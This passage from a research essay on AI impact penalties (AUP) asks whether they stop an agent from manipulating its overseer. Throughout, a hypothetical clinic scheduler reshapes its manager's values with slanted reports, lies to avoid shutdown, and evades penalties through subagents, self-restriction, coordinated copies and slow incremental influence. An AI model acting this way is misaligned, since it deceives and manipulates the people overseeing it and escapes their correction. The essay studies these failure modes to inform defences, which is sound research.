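Now suppose that making the manager indifferent reduces the plan's value by 2 instead of 12. The manipulative plan is then worth 14 + 9 = 23, so it is the best action for the original goal. It passes even the strict rule and incurs no penalty, so the scheduler chooses it at every λ. The strict rule prevents manipulation that is worthwhile only because of the penalty, which happens when the reduction is between 9 and 9 + 10λ. When the reduction is below 9, the scheduler would manipulate her even without a penalty, and the rule allows it.

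In discussion of the proposal, a reader objected that a step taken to get around the penalty could also help slightly with the task. Turner replied that such a step would probably help less than the most helpful action available. This is plausible when getting around the penalty takes the agent away from its task. But avoiding shutdown usually helps with the task, because an agent can achieve more of almost any goal if it stays on. Turner's list of open problems includes whether his simple test was sufficient.

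### Restricting its own future actions

Stuart Armstrong's objection to AUP, from his 2020 *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, doesn't depend on how people react. AUP measures what an agent could do in the future, so an agent can lower the measurement by restricting its own future actions. Armstrong compared this to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without being able to go to them.

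In one of his examples, a robot is rewarded for reaching a blue button and penalized for becoming more able to reach a red one. The direct route to the blue button passes close to the red button, so the robot normally takes a longer route. If it first makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can take the direct route without becoming more able to reach the red button. The penalty was meant to limit the robot's abilities, but now it only stops the robot from pressing the red button.

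An agent can get a similar result by restricting itself and having another system, usually called a subagent, pursue its goal. This works because the penalty measures only what the first agent could do. The first agent must give up some control over the subagent, because if it could order the subagent to do anything, the subagent's abilities would count as its own. Armstrong concluded that subagents can undermine limits on gaining ability but not limits on losing it, and Naiff and Goel summarize the result the same way. A penalty that counts both gives the agent more constraints to satisfy at once, though Armstrong thought a sufficiently capable agent could probably satisfy them.

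In 2018, Turner argued that creating a high-impact successor was about as impactful as being that successor. When he introduced the own-reward form, he added that an agent couldn't use a subagent to remove the penalty without destroying its own ability to pursue its goal. Armstrong answered that the subagent could pursue the goal instead. Once the subagent existed, the first agent could stay inactive, and inaction never incurs a penalty.

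Turner largely accepted this objection. He said he would be surprised if it proved insurmountable, because earlier objections to AUP had turned out to be fixable design problems, but he thought there was a significant chance Armstrong was right. Armstrong drew the opposite conclusion from the same history, because he had repeatedly found ways to break the impact measures people proposed.

### Influence through another system or person

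A reader of Armstrong's post observed that the penalty doesn't distinguish humans from subagents, which matters when an agent influences its overseer through someone else.

Using a messenger doesn't by itself avoid the penalty. If the scheduler gets a nurse to plead with the manager, and she is as likely to succeed as the scheduler, the scheduler's prospects change just as they would if it had pleaded directly. The penalty for preventing an imminent shutdown is still 8λ, and the one-step comparison still misses a shutdown due one step later.

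Armstrong's argument applies when the other person's efforts don't raise the agent's own measured ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. Suppose the penalty uses a broad set of these goals. A nurse who values speed for its own sake and ignores the scheduler's requests makes fewer of them easier for the scheduler to achieve than a nurse who does whatever it asks. She might still persuade the manager to shorten every consultation. The penalty is therefore smaller when the scheduler gets a nurse's help by changing her values than when it gains command of her.

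The penalty can also miss influence that several agents have together. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing that if two AIs have the same task, and each would take over if the other stopped, each can regard its own impact as close to zero. Suppose the clinic has two schedulers, and the manager will switch both off after this step unless at least one reassures her. One reassuring report has a 0.8 chance of working, and a second adds nothing. If each scheduler expects the other to send such a report, its next state is worth 8 whether or not it sends one too. The penalty for each is therefore zero, even though their reports together have a 0.8 chance of preventing a shutdown. Neither gains by adding its own report, but a very small advantage, such as reassuring reports being quicker to write, would be enough for both to send one.

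## Adding protection for the overseer's preferences

AUP does not penalize what an overseer loses when her values change, unless the designer writes an auxiliary goal about those values. In the clinic, a change in the manager's values could make no difference to the scheduler, raise its reward immediately, make shutdown less likely, or bring it resources or loyalty. Researchers have proposed several methods that might cover more of these cases. They differ in how much the agent must know about people, and most also discourage some influence that the manager would welcome.

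### Measuring what the overseer can attain

The designer could calculate the manager's attainable utility as well as the scheduler's. But her values can change, so the result depends on which values the designer uses. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) represents this by replacing the single reward function of ordinary reinforcement learning, R, with a family of reward functions, R_θ. Here θ stands for what the person currently wants, and the AI's actions can change it. The same event can then receive different rewards when θ differs.

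Suppose a day of long consultations is worth 1 to the manager while she values conversation, but only 0.2 once she values speed. A day of short consultations is worth 0.2 to her while she values conversation and 1 once she values speed. She runs the clinic according to whichever value she holds, and each step lasts one day. The table compares the scheduler doing nothing with the scheduler changing her value from conversation to speed and then doing nothing.

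| What the designer measures | After the no-op | After reshaping | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she could attain for conversation if she pursued it | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| What she will attain, judged by her original values | 10 | 2 | −8 |
| What she will attain, judged by the values she then holds | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| What she will attain, judged by her new values | 2 | 10 | +8 |

The first row is attainable utility in the strict sense. It stays the same because she could still run long consultations, even though she no longer wants to. Applying AUP's measure to the overseer therefore misses the change in what she wants. The loss appears only if the designer predicts what she will do and judges it by her original values. Judged by her new values, the change is an improvement, so an agent that maximized this number would have a reason to cause it.

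In 2020, Turner proposed a concept that uses the original goals, which he called non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on leaves people no worse off, for any goal in the set, than leaving it off would. For every goal P in the set,

V_P(AI on) ≥ V_P(AI off)

V_P is the value people would attain for P if P were their goal, given how they would really act, weaknesses included. A manager who starts out wanting long consultations but ends up running short ones after reading slanted reports attains little for her original goal, so the scheduler has obstructed her. The definition can cover all four cases because it doesn't depend on whether the scheduler gained anything.

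Turner's test for manipulation also compares different goals. He imagined asking an AI to help him choose shoes. If he would end up buying blue shoes no matter what kind he had wanted at first, the AI is probably manipulating him. In the clinic, the test would pair the same scheduler with two versions of the manager, one who starts out valuing conversation and one who starts out valuing speed. If both end up running short consultations, the scheduler looks manipulative.

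The test can fail a scheduler that reports honestly and pass one that manipulates. If long consultations were spreading an infection in the waiting room, honest reports would lead both managers to shorten them, so their choices would no longer depend on their original values. A scheduler that turned each manager to the opposite value would pass, because their choices would still depend on those original values. Non-obstruction would rule out that scheduler, since both managers would do badly by their original goals.

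But non-obstruction compares the AI with having no AI at all, so useful work can offset the harm from manipulation. Suppose the manager would attain 6 for her original goal if she did the bookings herself, and 10 with an honest scheduler. A scheduler that changes her values completely would leave her with 2, so it is obstructive. One that changes them slightly might leave her with 7, which is 3 less than with the honest scheduler but still more than 6, so it is non-obstructive.

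Joe Collman, in a written response to Turner, argued that non-obstruction can also forbid good advice. Suppose people can't yet tell whether they want P or Q, and follow the same plan either way. Their plan is ideal for Q. The AI knows another plan that is 99% as good for Q, but the current plan does only 40% as well as it for P. Telling people about the other plan would slightly lower what they attain for Q, so a strictly non-obstructive AI has to keep quiet. Collman thought such cases would be common, because people often pursue some narrow goal very effectively by mistake. The AI would then have to protect their success at that goal, and might even have to lock in the mistake.

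Collman later reported that he and Turner agreed this was a problem, and that Turner suggested allowing a small margin. The AI could recommend the second plan if it only had to preserve 98% of what people could attain without it.

Collman also worried that the result depends on how competent the AI assumes people to be. If it assumes that they pursue every goal well, it can act in ways that are fine for competent people and disastrous for everyone else. For example, if a scheduler predicts that the manager will see through a slanted report, it will calculate that she will still attain 10, even if she will really attain 2.

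Turner replied that he had meant non-obstruction as a way to think about why people want corrigibility, never as a rule for an AI to follow when choosing actions. He compared it to Kepler's laws, which are not a method of travelling to the moon. He accepted that nobody can work out how a person would act under every possible goal, and added that the idea may stop making sense if people have no definite goal. Stuart Armstrong had observed that the strongest protection against manipulation requires knowledge of human values. Turner thought non-obstruction explained why, since to avoid harming people's prospects for any goal, an AI has to distinguish helpful persuasion from persuasion that exploits them.

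### Penalizing changes in preferences

A designer could instead penalize changes in the manager's preferences directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed such a penalty for the systems that choose what people see in an online feed, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. These systems can increase engagement by making users easier to satisfy. The usual engagement figures wouldn't show a problem if a system completely replaced a user's preferences but the user kept clicking.

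Carroll and colleagues first train a model on records of what users saw and what they chose. The model simulates how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender before anyone deploys it. The researchers then compare this development with one they are willing to treat as safe. If *x* is the item a user chooses at time *t*, *u* is her simulated preferences and *u*(safe) is the preferences she would have had on the safe path, the distance is

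D = Σₜ E[x · u − x · u(safe)]

The product x · u is how much she values the item, so D is how much more she values her choices than she would have with safe preferences.

In the clinic, a day of short consultations is worth 1 by the manager's reshaped values and 0.2 by her original ones. With the usual discounting, the daily difference of 0.8 adds up to 8. Suppose she runs short consultations after each of the four changes, and the designer subtracts μ times D from the scheduler's reward, where μ is a separate penalty weight.

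| Effect of the change on the scheduler | Benefit to the scheduler | The penalty outweighs the benefit when μ is above about |
|---|---|---|
| None, except that slanted reports save 0.01 per step | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Its reward rises immediately | 5 | 0.63 |
| Shutdown becomes less likely | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| It gains a second clinic | 9 | 1.13 |

A weight above 1.13 therefore prevents all four changes. It doesn't discourage ordinary bookings or a switch to battery power, because these don't change the manager's preferences. In the worked example, no value of λ achieves this with AUP, since every λ high enough to prevent reshaping also stops the scheduler from protecting itself against the storm.

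The formula can still fail to penalize a change in the manager's preferences that doesn't affect her choices. If she stops caring about long consultations but keeps running them out of habit, the difference is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 per day, and the formula would reward the scheduler for this change. A designer could count only positive differences or use another distance measure, which Carroll and colleagues say would be easy to substitute.

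The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose preferences changed according to a model from earlier research. A recommender that optimized long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point. A short-sighted recommender, which considered only immediate engagement, did the same to a lesser degree. By the researchers' measure, the long-term recommender was 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which was 40% worse than a recommender trained with the penalty. The learned model predicted the changes almost as well as one given the true rules. These results show that the calculation can work when designers know roughly how people's choices reflect their preferences, as the method assumes, but not that it would work on real people.

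Choosing the safe path is harder. Carroll and colleagues considered using users' initial preferences, but called this very crude because people change their minds for many good reasons. Using initial preferences would also give an agent a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause, as AUP's starting-state baseline does. For example, the agent might stop a nurse from persuading the manager that shorter consultations were better.

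Their other candidate is how preferences would develop if users saw randomly chosen items, which they treat as an approximation to having no recommender. For the scheduler, this might mean reports on randomly chosen topics. Any list of safe changes will be incomplete, so the penalty will also fall on some harmless changes, and the researchers accept this drawback.

That drawback is serious when the agent has something important to tell its overseer. Suppose the scheduler discovers that some urgent patients leave untreated because long consultations keep them waiting. The manager would want to know this, and would shorten the consultations if she did. The model infers her preferences from her choices, so it would treat her decision as the same change in preferences that slanted reports produce, with a penalty of 8μ. Random reports would probably never have mentioned the problem, so the second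 baseline gives nearly the same penalty. If the scheduler earns no reward for telling her, any weight above zero would keep it silent.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) give reasons to doubt that a correct baseline exists. Drawing on psychology and economics, they argue that people form many of their preferences through interaction, including interaction with technology. Even asking people what they prefer can change their answer. In one well-known experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when researchers described its results as survival rates instead of death rates, although the probabilities were identical. A clinic that questioned its manager every week to check for changes in her values might therefore cause some of those changes.

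Kanwal and Tran also divide preferences into layers of short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. The manager might care about her patients as much as ever but come to think that speed serves them best. Whether this counts as preference reshaping depends on which layer the designer measures. Kanwal and Tran add that societies deliberately shape some preferences, for example through moral education and campaigns against smoking. They would judge an AI by how it affects the way people's preferences develop over time, including whether people endorse the result on reflection. This standard would allow the scheduler to warn the manager about untreated patients, but the designer would have to judge her reasoning instead of measuring a distance.

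An agent can still have an incentive to influence people's preferences when its calculation leaves out preference change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows that existing alignment techniques may systematically encourage questionable influence when a person's reward function can change.

### Removing the agent's reason to change them

A different approach prevents the scheduler from benefiting when the manager's values change, instead of including those values in the penalty. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. People's preferences are their main example. A designer using their method needs to decide only that the agent shouldn't use people's preferences as a means to an end, not which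 preferences are good.

The method follows the causal routes by which an action affects reward. A slanted report might increase the scheduler's reward by saving computing time, and it might also do so by changing the manager's values. A path-specific objective counts the first route and ignores the second. To score an action, the designer calculates the reward it would bring if the manager's values developed as they would after some default action:

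Score(a) = E[total reward if the agent takes *a*, with *h* developing as it would after the default action]

As before, *h* stands for what the manager values. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained on this score has no incentive to control the delicate part of the world. In their diagrams, such an incentive requires a chain of arrows from the action, through the delicate state, to the reward. The calculation breaks every such chain by removing the arrows into the delicate state.

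Suppose the scheduler could earn 1.5 per step instead of 1 if the manager wanted speed. In the path-specific calculation, she still wants long consultations, so the scheduler's total is 10 whether or not it tries to change her mind, and the benefit of 5 disappears. The benefits of 0.83 from a lower risk of shutdown and 9 from the second clinic disappear in the same way. The method therefore removes the scheduler's incentive in three of the four cases.

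This protection does nothing in the remaining case, where the manager's values make no difference to the scheduler. The saving of 0.01 per step comes from shorter computing time, which the objective still counts, so the scheduler sends slanted reports and the manager's values change as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may still systematically affect the delicate state while pursuing something else. They distinguish their aim from AUP's for this reason, since their agent doesn't try to use people's preferences or to leave them alone.

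Whether this is safe depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, meaning that actions without a motive are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut under random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and others try to influence them in many directions. A manager who gets all her information about the clinic from one scheduler every morning has less of this protection. The short-sighted recommender is also a warning, because it shifted simulated users' preferences without planning to. Farquhar and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to prove that a system is stable.

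The designer also needs a causal model of how the agent's actions affect the manager's values and how those values affect the agent's reward. Except for effects within a single step, the designer can't work out from experiments alone how much of an action's effect on the reward came through the manager's values and how much came another way. The designer has to assume the answer and calculate the score in simulation.

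The designer must also decide what counts as delicate. When the scheduler talks the manager out of a shutdown by lying about the booking system, it changes her beliefs rather than her values, so protecting only her values doesn't remove its motive to lie. The designer could protect her beliefs as well, but then the scheduler would have no reason to correct a false belief. *Human Control* identifies this weakness in causal indifference, a related method that stops an agent from counting its own influence on whether people ask it to shut down. This removes the agent's incentive to mislead people but gives it no incentive to inform them properly.

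Combining a path-specific objective with a penalty on preference change would reduce the drawbacks of each. The objective removes the three large benefits, so the penalty only has to outweigh the saving of 0.1, and a weight just above 0.01 is enough. Suppose the scheduler earns 0.5 for accurately answering the manager's question about untreated patients, and the answer would change her preferences by a distance of 8. With a weight of 1.13, the penalty would be about 9 and the scheduler would stay silent, but with a weight of 0.02 the penalty would be 0.16 and it would answer. The designer would have to calculate the penalty from the manager's real predicted values, outside the path-specific score, which would give the scheduler a small incentive to keep her values as they are.

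### Ranking honesty and deference above the task

Two of the five objectives in Nayebi's design, truthfulness and the AUP term, could discourage a change to the manager's values, and both rank above the task.

The truthfulness objective gives +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise. Each message must be in a formal language that describes the physical state of the world and the agent's observations, and it counts as true, in this narrow sense, if it matches them. The false claim about the old booking system would therefore earn the scheduler −1, because the system still works. A report that waiting times fell by ten minutes would count as true if they did fall by that much.

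The scheduler could send such a report every morning and never mention the patients who left feeling that nobody had listened. Each message would be true, yet after a year the manager might care only about speed. The statement that long consultations are wasteful is harder to classify, since it expresses a judgement that the physical state doesn't make true or false. The scheduler would have to leave it out or replace it with a factual claim, such as how many minutes a consultation ran over.

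Nayebi recognizes that true statements can mislead, and argues that the AUP term blocks those that lead to irreversible outcomes. His term compares what the agent believes about the next state after acting with what it would believe after doing nothing:

Penalty = (1/k) · Σᵢ |E[uᵢ(next state) after the no-op] − E[uᵢ(next state) after the action]|

The term uses *k* auxiliary scores, *u*, each between 0 and 1, and can register a change in the manager's values only if one of these scores depends on them. Nayebi suggests scores for whether the off switch works, whether shutdown is still reachable, and whether the agent's own objectives are intact. His formula for reachability takes the highest probability of shutdown over everything that people or the environment might do, so it measures whether the manager could switch the agent off, regardless of whether she would. If true but selective reports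 make her unwilling to press the switch, all three scores stay the same.

Suppose the designer adds a fourth score, equal to 1 if the manager values long consultations and 0 if she doesn't. Completely changing this preference in a single step then produces a penalty of 1/4. With the weights Nayebi requires, a penalty this large can outweigh anything the agent could gain from its task, so the term would cover all four cases.

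The new score would also register changes that the scheduler could easily reverse, which ordinary AUP barely penalizes. The score depends on what the manager values at the next step, so it drops from 1 to 0 when the scheduler changes her values, even if the scheduler could change them back the day after.

A slow change is harder to prevent. Suppose the fourth score can take intermediate values, and 250 daily reports bring it from 1 to 0 in equal steps. Each report lowers the score by 0.004 and receives a penalty of only 0.001. The penalty stays small because every comparison starts from the values she has already reached. Nayebi offers two ways of treating small penalties. One ignores changes below a chosen margin, so with a margin of 0.01, none of the 250 reports would be penalized. The other rounds every change up to a minimum size, so each report would carry a penalty large enough to outweigh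 the task. But rounding up would also block a true report that changed her view slightly for good reasons, however useful it was.

Nayebi proves that his agent will on average leave people no worse off than immediate shutdown would, but the proof assumes a vigilant overseer who switches the agent off whenever continuing would be worse. An agent that has changed its overseer's values may have removed that vigilance. Nayebi also says the design isn't ready for current language models.

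### Keeping the overseer vigilant

*Human Control* makes vigilance something the agent has to ensure. The paper defines an agent as "shutdown instructable" if it satisfies three conditions:

- **Obedience:** it shuts down whenever the human asks.
- **Vigilance:** the human asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue has a lower expected utility for her than stopping it.
- **Caution:** stopping it leaves her no worse off than a neutral level of utility, so it can't make itself indispensable.

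Carey and Everitt prove that an agent with all three properties benefits the human on average. They also show that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive, in Turner's sense, under every change to the human's values and behaviour that leaves her vigilant. These changes are hypothetical, not caused by the agent, and test whether she would still be in control if she wanted something else.

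The definition rules out reshaping only when it does enough harm. Without the scheduler, the manager attains 6 for her original goal. If slanted reports leave her with 2, she ought to ask for shutdown, and if she no longer wants to, the scheduler fails to ensure vigilance. If they leave her with 7, she has no need to ask for shutdown, so the scheduler can satisfy all three conditions. This applies to each of the four cases, since the definition doesn't include the scheduler's own benefit. If the designer calculates her utility from her new values, even the complete change is allowed.

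Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a shutdown instructable agent could still influence someone's mood, preferences or instructions about other matters, if it did enough good to compensate. Their example is an agent that cures cancer and manipulates people into giving it more computing power. The agent might even manipulate the human into being vigilant.

Checking for vigilance also requires the human's utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who had this function could build an agent to maximize it, so the definition is more useful as a standard for judging other methods. They suggest AUP as a way to achieve caution, because it encourages small or reversible effects. For vigilance, they suggest methods such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits in front of the human. On this view, AUP keeps the harm from shutdown low, but another method is needed to keep the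 human willing to request it.

### Replacing attainable utilities with reviewers' scores

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the structure of AUP's penalty but lets designers choose what it measures. A group of reviewers, which could be people, smaller language models or simple checks, scores each action the agent proposes. The penalty adds up how far each reviewer's score differs from the score for a safe baseline action:

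Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, baseline)|

The scores, *q*, can measure things other than someone's ability to achieve goals. For example, a reviewer could score the scheduler's report for slant without predicting what the manager will value in a year. This could cover all four cases, including the one where the scheduler has nothing to gain. Suppose a slanted report saves the scheduler 0.01, and three reviewers' scores for it differ from their scores for a balanced report by a total of 0.6. Any λ above about 0.017 then makes the scheduler send the balanced report. If none of the reviewers looks for slant, the penalty may be close to zero.

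The method also adjusts λ automatically. After each action, the system records a loss, ℓ, between 0 and 1, and updates the weight:

New λ = old λ + η · (ℓ − α)

Here α is the average loss the designer will tolerate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. The paper proves that the average recorded loss eventually falls to α or below, even in hostile conditions, if the baseline causes no loss and every other action has a nonzero penalty. In tests with a coding agent told to insert security flaws and with text-based games involving moral choices, the actual rates stayed close to the targets. Neither test measured changes in a real overseer's values.

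For the clinic, suppose λ starts at 1, α is 0.05 and η is 0.1. While the scheduler sends balanced reports, there is no loss and λ falls by 0.005 a day. After 197 days it drops below 0.017, and the scheduler sends a slanted report. If someone records this as a loss of 1, λ rises by 0.095, which prevents another slanted report for about 19 days. The scheduler then slants roughly one report in twenty, as the 5% target permits. This would slow any change in the manager's values but not rule it out. The paper warns that controlling a long-run average isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes, and a lasting change in someone's values might need only one successful attempt.

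The result is worse if the manager records the losses herself. Once she has come to value speed, she may see nothing wrong with a slanted report and record a loss of 0. The weight then keeps falling, and the scheduler can slant every report while the average recorded loss stays below its target. The clinic would do better to have the losses recorded by someone who doesn't receive the reports and has a written statement of what the manager valued before the clinic started using the scheduler.

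## Estimating how much manipulation risk remains

The worked examples show which kinds of influence on an overseer escape the penalty, but not how much harm that influence could do. Turner argued that agents rarely cause a catastrophe except by gaining power, which AUP is meant to discourage. The opposing worry is that serious harm can build up without any gain in power. How much risk remains depends partly on how much AI systems can change what people think and value, and on how long those changes last. Researchers have only begun to measure this.

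### Catastrophe through power

*The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2020) proposed that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". An unaligned goal differs from what people want, and an optimal policy is the best way to pursue a goal.

If the conjecture is true, an agent with no incentive to gain power has no reason to choose a catastrophic plan, unless its goal directly requires catastrophe. In the clinic example, AUP can penalize the scheduler for reshaping the manager's values to get a second clinic, because doing so gains it power. If its reports happen to make her stop caring about long consultations, the scheduler gains no power, so by this argument its influence should rarely lead to catastrophe.

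In 2020, a reader worried that AUP doesn't stop an agent from learning how to convince people to do things. Turner asked why an agent would talk anyone into something catastrophic if it weren't trying to become more able to achieve its own goal. He also thought the danger came from changes in who holds power. If an agent already had a lot of power and hadn't caused a catastrophe, its continued existence didn't worry him much.

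Later that year he published probabilities for several of his claims.

| Claim | Turner's probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 70% | None, though he noted that Krakovna had offered intuitions against it |
| Idealized AUP prevents catastrophe | 85% | The conjecture is true |
| A simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists | 25% | Concerns only the goal that designers specify, not whether training produces an agent that pursues it |
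| Penalizing gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal works better than penalizing gains for other goals | 65% | The agent is more capable than humans |
| Some version of AUP solves side effects for an extremely wide range of real tasks | 65% | The agent is less capable than humans |

Multiplying the first two figures gives about a 60% probability that the conjecture is true and idealized AUP prevents catastrophe. Turner gave no figure for how well AUP would do if the conjecture were false.

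"Idealized AUP" means an agent penalized for changing its power in the intuitive sense of the word. Turner distinguished this from any of his formulas. The scheduler, for example, could raise its reward from 1 to 1.5 per step by making the manager want speed. Many people would say that it gains power over her by changing what she wants, but equation 5 gives a penalty of zero because the scheduler could have done the same thing a step later. The 85% therefore doesn't apply to equation 5, and Turner was much less confident, at 25%, that any simple formula would work.

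Turner's definition of catastrophe is also narrow. A reader described an AI assistant whose measure of health is highest when the patient is dead, because a dead person can't get sick. The assistant could kill its patient without gaining any power. Turner agreed that an agent might do bad things like this, but by "catastrophe" he meant something close to an existential threat to humanity. The conjecture could therefore be true and still allow a great deal of harm far below that threshold, such as a clinic rushing its patients for thirty years.

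In 2021 Turner told AXRP that he was no longer as excited about using impact penalties to make a very capable AI safe, although he doesn't seem to have published revised probabilities. Even if designers could reliably limit an AI's impact, he expected competing firms to keep raising the limit to get more useful work, until one of them raised it too far. The clinic faces a small version of this pressure, because it might lower λ to let the scheduler protect itself against power cuts.

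### Harm that builds up slowly

Turner also relied on approval incentives to restrain an agent that people can still switch off. These incentives work well against sudden harm, but less well when each step is too small to object to and makes the next seem more normal.

Suppose a slightly slanted report saves the scheduler 0.01 in computing time and carries a 0.001 chance that the manager will notice, object and switch it off. The expected loss from that risk is 0.9 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.009, so sending the report is just worthwhile. By the next day her standards have moved a little, so a slightly more slanted report carries the same risk. If this continues for 250 reports, the probability that she never objects is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%, even though she might have rejected the last report immediately if it had arrived on the first day.

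A penalty on gains alone does not count any of this, because each report slightly lowers the scheduler's chance of survival. Counting losses as well would increase the penalty for each report by 0.01λ, enough to stop the reports once λ was above about 0.1. This favours counting losses, although doing so can also give the scheduler a reason to make the manager less likely to object.

Influence can also be spread across many people. Suppose a company runs a separate copy of the scheduler in each of 10,000 clinics and will decide at the end of this step whether to withdraw the product. If every copy slants its report, the managers complain less and the chance of withdrawal falls by 0.4. Each copy accounts for only 0.00004 of that fall, so its penalty is 0.0004λ. If slanting the report also saves the copy 0.01, slanting remains worthwhile until λ reaches about 26.

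The result changes if the designer treats all the copies as one agent. Slanting every report then raises the value of the next state by 4 per clinic, so the penalty is 4λ per clinic, and slanting stops being worthwhile when λ is above about 0.9. The managers receive the same reports in both cases, but separate penalties discourage the copies much less because each copy counts only its own share of the effect on survival and keeps all of its own saving. If the managers' new values don't affect whether the company keeps the product, even the combined penalty is zero.

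### The 2019 dispute about impact measures

In 2019, Turner asked other researchers for their best reasons to be pessimistic about impact measures. Krakovna's main concern was that a measure designed without information about human values would mostly track things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules. One person's values could easily get lost among them. She suggested learning what matters from the state of the world before the agent acts, since people have already arranged much of it to suit themselves, or choosing auxiliary goals that sample a broad range of things people care about. Either approach would require some information about human values. Krakovna didn't mind this, as long as designing the measure stayed easier than learning human values in full.

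Krakovna was also concerned about butterfly effects. Taking a different route to work may change which people are eventually born, so if every effect counts, there are no low-impact actions. People deal with this by holding each other responsible only for effects that are easy to predict. She warned that an AI following the same rule might have a reason to cause harm in ways that are hard to predict. Designers could limit the AI's ability to model the effects of its actions, but this would also make it less useful.

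Reports can slowly change someone's values in ways that are hard to predict. Suppose the clinic gives its scheduler an auxiliary goal about what the manager values, but the scheduler can't predict how a year of reports will affect her values. It then calculates no change in its ability to achieve that goal, so it receives no penalty.

Turner replied that Krakovna and others kept treating AUP as a measure of changes to the world, when it measures changes in what an agent can achieve. He asked them to compare rotating a distant shell of the universe that nobody can ever reach with ruining the Earth while leaving the person choosing with what they need to survive. Under a measure based on which states remain reachable, the rotation has an enormous impact. Under attainable utility, ruining the Earth has the larger impact, as most people would say, because the unreachable stars were never any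 use to anyone.

That answers the objection about irrelevant physical changes, but not the one about the overseer's values. Shah distinguished Turner's theory of impact, which concerns people's ability to achieve their true goals, from the AUP method, which has to use other goals in their place. A change in the manager's values is hard to account for even under the theory. Turner was 95% confident that the theory describes how people feel impacted, but a manager who has come to prefer speed may not feel that anything has happened to her.

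After further discussion, Krakovna concluded that the measure could avoid depending on how the designer describes the world, but only if the designer used the coarsest description that preserves every difference relevant to the true goal. For example, if the true goal rewards having a vase of any colour, the description should ignore colour. By the same reasoning, if the true goal depends on what the manager values, the description must include her values, so the designer has to know that they matter before the measure can register them.

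Shah predicted that AUP as Turner imagined it would rule out most interesting plans, both useful and catastrophic. He expected that loosening the penalty enough to allow the useful plans would also allow the catastrophic ones. Turner left most of his detailed answer to his 2020 posts, where he argued that catastrophic plans would usually involve gaining far more power than reasonable ones. But changing someone's values may involve gaining no power at all, in which case that difference wouldn't help the penalty rule it out.

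### How far AI systems can move opinions

Both sides of this argument make assumptions about how persuasive an AI can be. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

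The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the debaters returned after training against the AI that had beaten them, it still moved ratings 4.1 points more than they did.

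When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, it lost its advantage and did only as well as the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation with these limits, compared with about 37 without them. A clinic could limit the length of its scheduler's messages in the same way, but the scheduler would still be as effective as a very good human persuader. Requiring every claim to be true might not help much either, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People could also barely tell when a partner was making inaccurate claims.

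The effects had faded considerably when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. If 40% of each conversation's effect survives for a month and the effects add up, someone who has one such conversation a month would eventually shift by 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation, which is a modest increase. But the clinic manager reads a report every morning, and neither study measured the effect of daily contact.

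The participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them. The experiments therefore show what an AI can do when it tries to persuade someone, not how often an agent with some other task would try. A manager might also respond differently to a familiar scheduler, either because she trusts it more than a stranger or because she has learned to ignore it.

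### Choices, beliefs and values

People can change their opinion of a policy without changing their values. For example, someone may support a new railway after learning that it costs less than she thought. Checkable claims were persuasive in these experiments, which suggests that much of the effect came from changes in beliefs, although the researchers didn't measure values separately.

In their fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control conversation, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The AI changed what people did with one payment, with no sign that it made them more generous in general.

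Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, came closer to measuring values. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and others with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. Ratings for the first group of cases moved in the intended direction and were still there two weeks later. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers took as a sign that participants hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them.

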